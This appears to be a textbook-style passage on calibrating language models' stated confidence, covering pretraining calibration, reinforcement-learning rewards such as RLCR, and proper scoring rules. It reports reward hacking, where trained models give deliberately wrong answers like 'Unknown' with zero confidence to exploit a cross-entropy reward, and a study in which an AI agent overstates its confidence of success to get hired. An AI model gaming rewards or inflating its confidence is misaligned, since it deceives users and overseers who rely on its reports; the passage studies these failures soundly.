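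Its explanation is that, after a wrong answer, binary cross-entropy has a larger gradient with respect to the temperature than the log score does whenever the confidence is above one half, but this isn't always true. Suppose the reported probabilities are (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) and the top answer is wrong. Raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the binary cross-entropy by 1.13. It lowers the log score by 0.95 if the second class is correct, but by 1.64 if the third is. The more reliable advantage is that all 25,000 photographs help to fit one correction, whereas each of a thousand separate corrections would have only 25 positive examples.

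## Language models that state their confidence

Like an image classifier, a language model turns logits into probabilities with a softmax. The classes are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the model produces text by picking one token after another. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the loss is the log score of the next token in a huge collection of text. By the chain rule of probability, the log scores of a passage's tokens add up to the log score of the whole passage.

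Users care more about whether an answer is right than about its tokens. They can estimate the probability that it is right from the model's probabilities, or they can ask the model to state a confidence, such as 80%. Because a stated confidence is itself text, pretraining trains the model to imitate how people express confidence, regardless of how often its own answers are right.

### Calibrated meanings from next-token prediction

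When the answer to a question is a single letter, the model's confidence is the probability it gives that letter. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested for top-label calibration, with meanings as the classes.

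A model that is miscalibrated about meanings has a higher average log score than it could have, even though the loss is not defined in terms of meanings. Suppose the model gives its leading answer 70% probability on each of a set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the leading answer by 6/7, and of all other text by 4/3, would lower the average log score by D(0.6, 0.7) = 0.023. Relabelling 70% as 60% would lower the binary cross-entropy on the question "Is the leading answer right?" by the same amount.

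A language model can make this correction only token by token, starting with the first. An opening that always leads to "Paris" should lose a seventh of its probability. The opening "It's" should keep all of its probability if 70% of its continuations end in Paris. The model therefore has to estimate how likely each answer is before it has written one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such estimates, a small addition to the network is enough to make the correction. They then assume that pretraining produces any improvement this easy to learn.

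This account predicts that *base models*, which have had only pretraining, will be calibrated when they answer immediately. It does not predict calibration after reinforcement learning, which uses a different objective, or when a model reasons at length and can't predict its answer before it starts. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using four sets of mathematical and factual questions.

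Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step about school mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right even when many of the 50 attempts disagreed with it. In a more direct test, the models that could most easily learn to predict their own distribution of answers were the best calibrated.

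The evidence supports the predictions better than it supports the whole mechanism, which still has unproved steps. The theory also covers only questions like those in the training data, so it doesn't guarantee calibration on questions chosen because people commonly get them wrong. Sampling 50 answers to find out how far to trust one also takes a lot of compute.

### Why rewarding correctness encourages guessing

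After pretraining, developers often train models by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a question, a program gives the attempt a reward, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0. Stating 99% confidence in the guess does not lower the reward.

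Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, and its expected calibration error was 0.37, the error a model with 63% accuracy would have if it claimed certainty every time. On six other datasets, its accuracy was 54% and its calibration error 0.46, which is also consistent with claiming certainty every time. It looked well calibrated on one of them, CommonsenseQA, but only because about 90% of its answers there were right.

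One remedy is to give a reward of 0.5 for answering "I don't know". Guessing then earns less on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is below one half, but the model still isn't rewarded for distinguishing 60% confidence from 95%. In Damani and colleagues' test, this remedy reduced the calibration error only to 0.31.

### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

In Damani and colleagues' own method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence p. The reward is the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 − (1 − p)² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one.

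If an answer has a chance q of being right, its expected reward is

q − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)².

The expected reward is highest when p = q, as under any strictly proper rule. A calibrated answer then has an expected reward of p², which is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. The model therefore can't gain by giving a worse answer whose outcome is easier to forecast. For example, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has no Brier penalty, but its reward is 0.

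Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one, and a third with neither. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence.

For comparison, they also used binary cross-entropy to train a separate model of the same size to judge whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right.

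| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Its confidences also help somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though less than the low calibration error might suggest. Reporting 62% confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.235, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21.

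The separate judge came close, but it needs a second large model. In a similar experiment on mathematics, the judge matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and had a better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.17.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the RLCR model skipped its written analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Results varied across other models. RLCR reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

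A calibrated model can still be incoherent. If it gives different answers when asked the same question several times, its confidences in them may add up to more than 1, like those of the football forecaster who answered on three different days. The RLCR model's totals stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, though they were still much closer to 1 than the correctness-trained model's.

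*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) treats a large total of stated confidences as a sign that the model would accept almost any plausible answer. In its experiments, models stated their confidence in ten candidate answers to each question, and the totals tended to be higher on questions the models got wrong.

### Why binary cross-entropy fails in the same place

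Suppose we replace the Brier penalty with binary cross-entropy. For a given answer, the best stated confidence is still its true chance of being right. But the expected reward for an honest report becomes

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is the chance of being right minus the entropy. At q = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. The model therefore does better to answer "banana" and report 0% than to give an answer with an even chance of being right.

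| Chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier penalty | Expected reward with binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.225 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.311 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.193 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A serious attempt has a higher expected score than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence only if its chance of being right is above about 0.648. Below that threshold, the reward of 1 for correctness is too small to outweigh the entropy of an uncertain attempt, whereas a certain failure can be forecast perfectly and has no entropy. Strict propriety doesn't prevent this, because it concerns the best report on a given event, and here the model also chooses the event.

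The separate judge used the same loss without any such trouble, because the answers it graded were already fixed.

We can find out which penalties are safe by asking how the expected reward changes as answers improve. Let the reward be λ for a correct answer, minus a proper penalty S(p, 1) if the answer is right and S(p, 0) if it is wrong. For an honest report, the slope of the expected reward with respect to q is

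λ − S(q, 1) + S(q, 0).

(The report changes along with q, but this has no first-order effect because the honest report already minimises the expected penalty.) A better answer therefore never pays less if

S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) ≤ λ for every q.

For the Brier penalty, the left side is 1 − 2q, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For binary cross-entropy, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without bound as q approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded score. The size of the bound also matters, because with λ = 1 and twice the Brier penalty, an honest answer earns q(2q − 1), which is negative whenever q is between 0 and one half.

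Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a simpler test in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They show that a proper reward is safe if, when confidence is almost zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Both earn 0 under RLCR, but under binary cross-entropy the reward for the correct answer falls to minus infinity.

An unlimited penalty for confident wrong answers therefore does not weaken this incentive. Tan and colleagues give an example in which a correct answer scores p and a wrong one scores p + ln(1 − p). Apart from its sign and an added constant, this is MacKay's earthquake rule applied to the event that the answer is wrong.

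They also build safe rewards from a quiz that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so answering beats "I don't know" on average only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3. Each choice of t tests a single threshold, like Alice's decision about the umbrella, and averaging over thresholds produces a reward for a stated confidence. Weighting the thresholds by 2(1 − t) gives RLCR, and weighting them equally gives the reward based on the earthquake rule.

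### Does training find the exploit?

Damani and colleagues tried the unsafe reward on a small prediction game. Each of five options had an unknown probability, and the model had to predict the next draw from at most five past draws. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. With binary cross-entropy in the reward, the model soon answered −1 with zero confidence on nearly every question, and its calibration error and accuracy were both 0. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02.

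On HotpotQA, however, binary cross-entropy caused no collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and the calibration error was 0.07. Damani and colleagues concluded that the exploit might not appear on many datasets.

Tan and colleagues found it on several. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, after training with different rewards. BigMath and DeepMath are mathematics datasets. Some of the HotpotQA questions used here lack paragraphs needed to answer them.

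| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Minus Brier (RLCR) | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Minus twice Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Minus binary cross-entropy | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus 0.188 × binary cross-entropy | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
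| Earthquake rule | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

On DeepMath, both unsafe rewards reduced the model's accuracy to roughly zero. On HotpotQA with gaps, binary cross-entropy reduced the model's correct answers by about two thirds on easy questions and nine tenths on hard ones. By the end of training, some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The effect on BigMath was much smaller, so training doesn't always lead the model to the higher-reward strategy, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that.

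Multiplying the logarithm by 0.188 removed the problem. This factor is 1/ln 202, the largest multiple that satisfies the condition for every confidence between 1/203 and 202/203. Clipping stated confidences to that range would ensure that the condition always holds. However, scaling down the logarithm also weakens the incentive to report confidence accurately, compared with the reward for correctness.

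The earthquake reward is safe in theory, yet it lost 20 points on DeepMath. Training can fail to find better answers even when safety ensures that they earn more.

### Holding the answers fixed

If the reward contains only a calibration penalty, a model that controls its own answers can get the maximum reward without answering anything correctly. In Damani and colleagues' experiment with the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell to zero, but the Brier score and calibration error were perfect. Tan and colleagues saw almost the same result with either penalty on all their datasets.

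In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) avoid this by fixing the model's answer before it states its confidence, and rewarding only the confidence. The reward is minus the binary cross-entropy, with confidences clipped just short of 0 and 1. Binary cross-entropy is a sound choice here because the model can't make its answer easier to forecast. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions and report much better calibration, including on kinds of questions the model had not trained on.

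Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation with the Brier penalty, starting from the model they had trained for correctness. Accuracy stayed at 62% and the calibration error fell to 0.08, but the model's confidences barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A random right answer had a higher confidence than a random wrong one 53% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 69% under RLCR.

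One can also train stated confidences without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the model's probability wᵢ for writing each confidence from 0% to 100%, and average the squared error over them:

Σᵢ wᵢ(y − i/100)².

If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected loss is q(1 − q) plus the weighted average of (q − i/100)². The model therefore minimises this loss by putting all its probability on the percentage closest to q.

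After this training on HotpotQA, calibration error on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model. The loss is proper in all three cases, so propriety can't explain why the Qwen model improved less.

### The cost in accuracy

RLCR reduced accuracy only slightly in the original experiments, but sometimes by more in later ones. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics and compared RLCR with the correctness reward. On mathematical tests, accuracy was 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with the correctness reward for Qwen2.5-7B, 66.0% and 66.6% for Qwen3-8B, and 52.1% and 59.5% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In theory, better answers get a higher expected reward under RLCR, but this doesn't determine how quickly a model learns to give them. Raising an answer's chance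 of being correct from 10% to 20% increases the expected reward by only 0.03 under RLCR, compared with 0.1 under the correctness reward.

In Lee and Lee's alternative, the model also states a second confidence, r, in the reasoning behind its answer. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a multiple of (p − r)² when the answer is right, or minus a multiple of r² when it is wrong. With this reward, the Llama model reached 56.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.29 under RLCR.

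The added terms make the reward improper for the confidence in the answer. If both multiples are λ, the best reports are

p = q/(1 + λq(1 − q)) and r = qp.

At λ = 1, a model with an even chance of being right should state 40%. Better answers still have a higher expected reward, because that reward is q²/(1 + λq(1 − q)), which rises with q. The distortion may even help on unfamiliar questions, where these models are usually overconfident, but part of any improvement could come from a general shift towards lower stated confidence.

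The models trained in these experiments all had at most about 8 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are far larger, so the results may not carry over to them.

### Several answers at once

A doctor may want three possible diagnoses, each with a probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to this case. The model names K different answers and gives each a confidence. Its reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the K confidences.

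This is a sum over cells that covers only the cells the model names. With K = 3, a named answer with a chance q of being right contributes

q − q(1 − q)/3 = (2q + q²)/3

if its confidence is honest. The contribution rises with q, so the model should name the three likeliest answers. Binary cross-entropy would again cause trouble, though less of it. Because the penalty is an average over three answers while the correct answers are simply counted, only an answer with a chance below about 13% would earn less than a deliberately wrong one. But a third-best answer often has a chance that low.

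Suppose only one answer to a question can be right, and the model names the three most likely, which have chances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The remaining 0.3 belongs to answers it hasn't named. A formatting rule requires the three confidences to add up to at most 1. The reward does not depend on how the remaining 0.3 is divided among other answers, and the model does not have to state this division. Reporting the three chances honestly is still optimal, because the squared error scores each named answer as a separate yes-or-no question.

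In practice, the model often left too little probability for the answers it hadn't named. On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the correct answer was among its three only 27% of the time, but its confidences tended to add up to 1. If the true chances are 0.19, 0.05 and 0.03, reporting 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead adds 0.0625 to the average penalty, so the reward favours lower numbers. Puri and colleagues think the model had this tendency before this training, and that it produced smaller totals too rarely for the training to correct it.

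The table compares this method with single-answer RLCR, sampled three times. DDXPlus contains medical cases, which often have several acceptable diagnoses, and MBPP contains programming tasks.

| | DDXPlus | HotpotQA with gaps | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per set of three, single → multi | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 1.38 |
| Top-answer accuracy, single → multi | 55% → 43% | 17% → 19% | 27% → 48% |
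| Top-answer calibration error, single → multi | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Tokens for three answers, single → multi | 1,378 → 510 | 1,782 → 622 | 518 → 251 |

The multi-answer model found more correct answers in every case and used less than half as many tokens. But its first diagnosis was right much less often, and on HotpotQA its confidence in its first answer was much less reliable. The single-answer model is the better choice for someone who will act on only one diagnosis.

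When the possible answers are known in advance, a designer can make the list a partition by adding "none of these". Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, do this in a system that routes court documents to the right office. The probability that no listed office is suitable then has its own cell, so a proper score can grade it. In an open question, a "none of these" cell would let the score grade the 0.3 on unnamed answers, but it wouldn't show how that 0.3 divides among them.

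### When the user's trust is the reward

Even a model with a good estimate of its chance of success may misstate it if its payoff depends on something other than accuracy. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes a game in which an AI agent reports high or low confidence that it can do a task, and a user then decides whether to pay the agent to do it or do it herself. If hired, the agent receives its fee whether or not it succeeds.

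Honest reporting is not stable in this game. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck, so the agent could overstate its confidence without damaging its reputation.

Arghal and colleagues gave a language model the agent's role and told it the true chance of success on each task, so any misstatement came from the incentive and not from errors in estimating its own accuracy. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. When it had to estimate its own accuracy on real tasks, the incentive also made its calibration worse and its reports less informative.

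In a two-round version of the game, this way of reporting would eliminate 68% of what the user and the agent could gain from delegation. A user who understood the pattern could relabel the reports, as one can with a miscalibrated weather forecaster's forecasts. But 71% of the loss would remain, because the agent gives the same report for many tasks it will probably complete and many it will probably fail.
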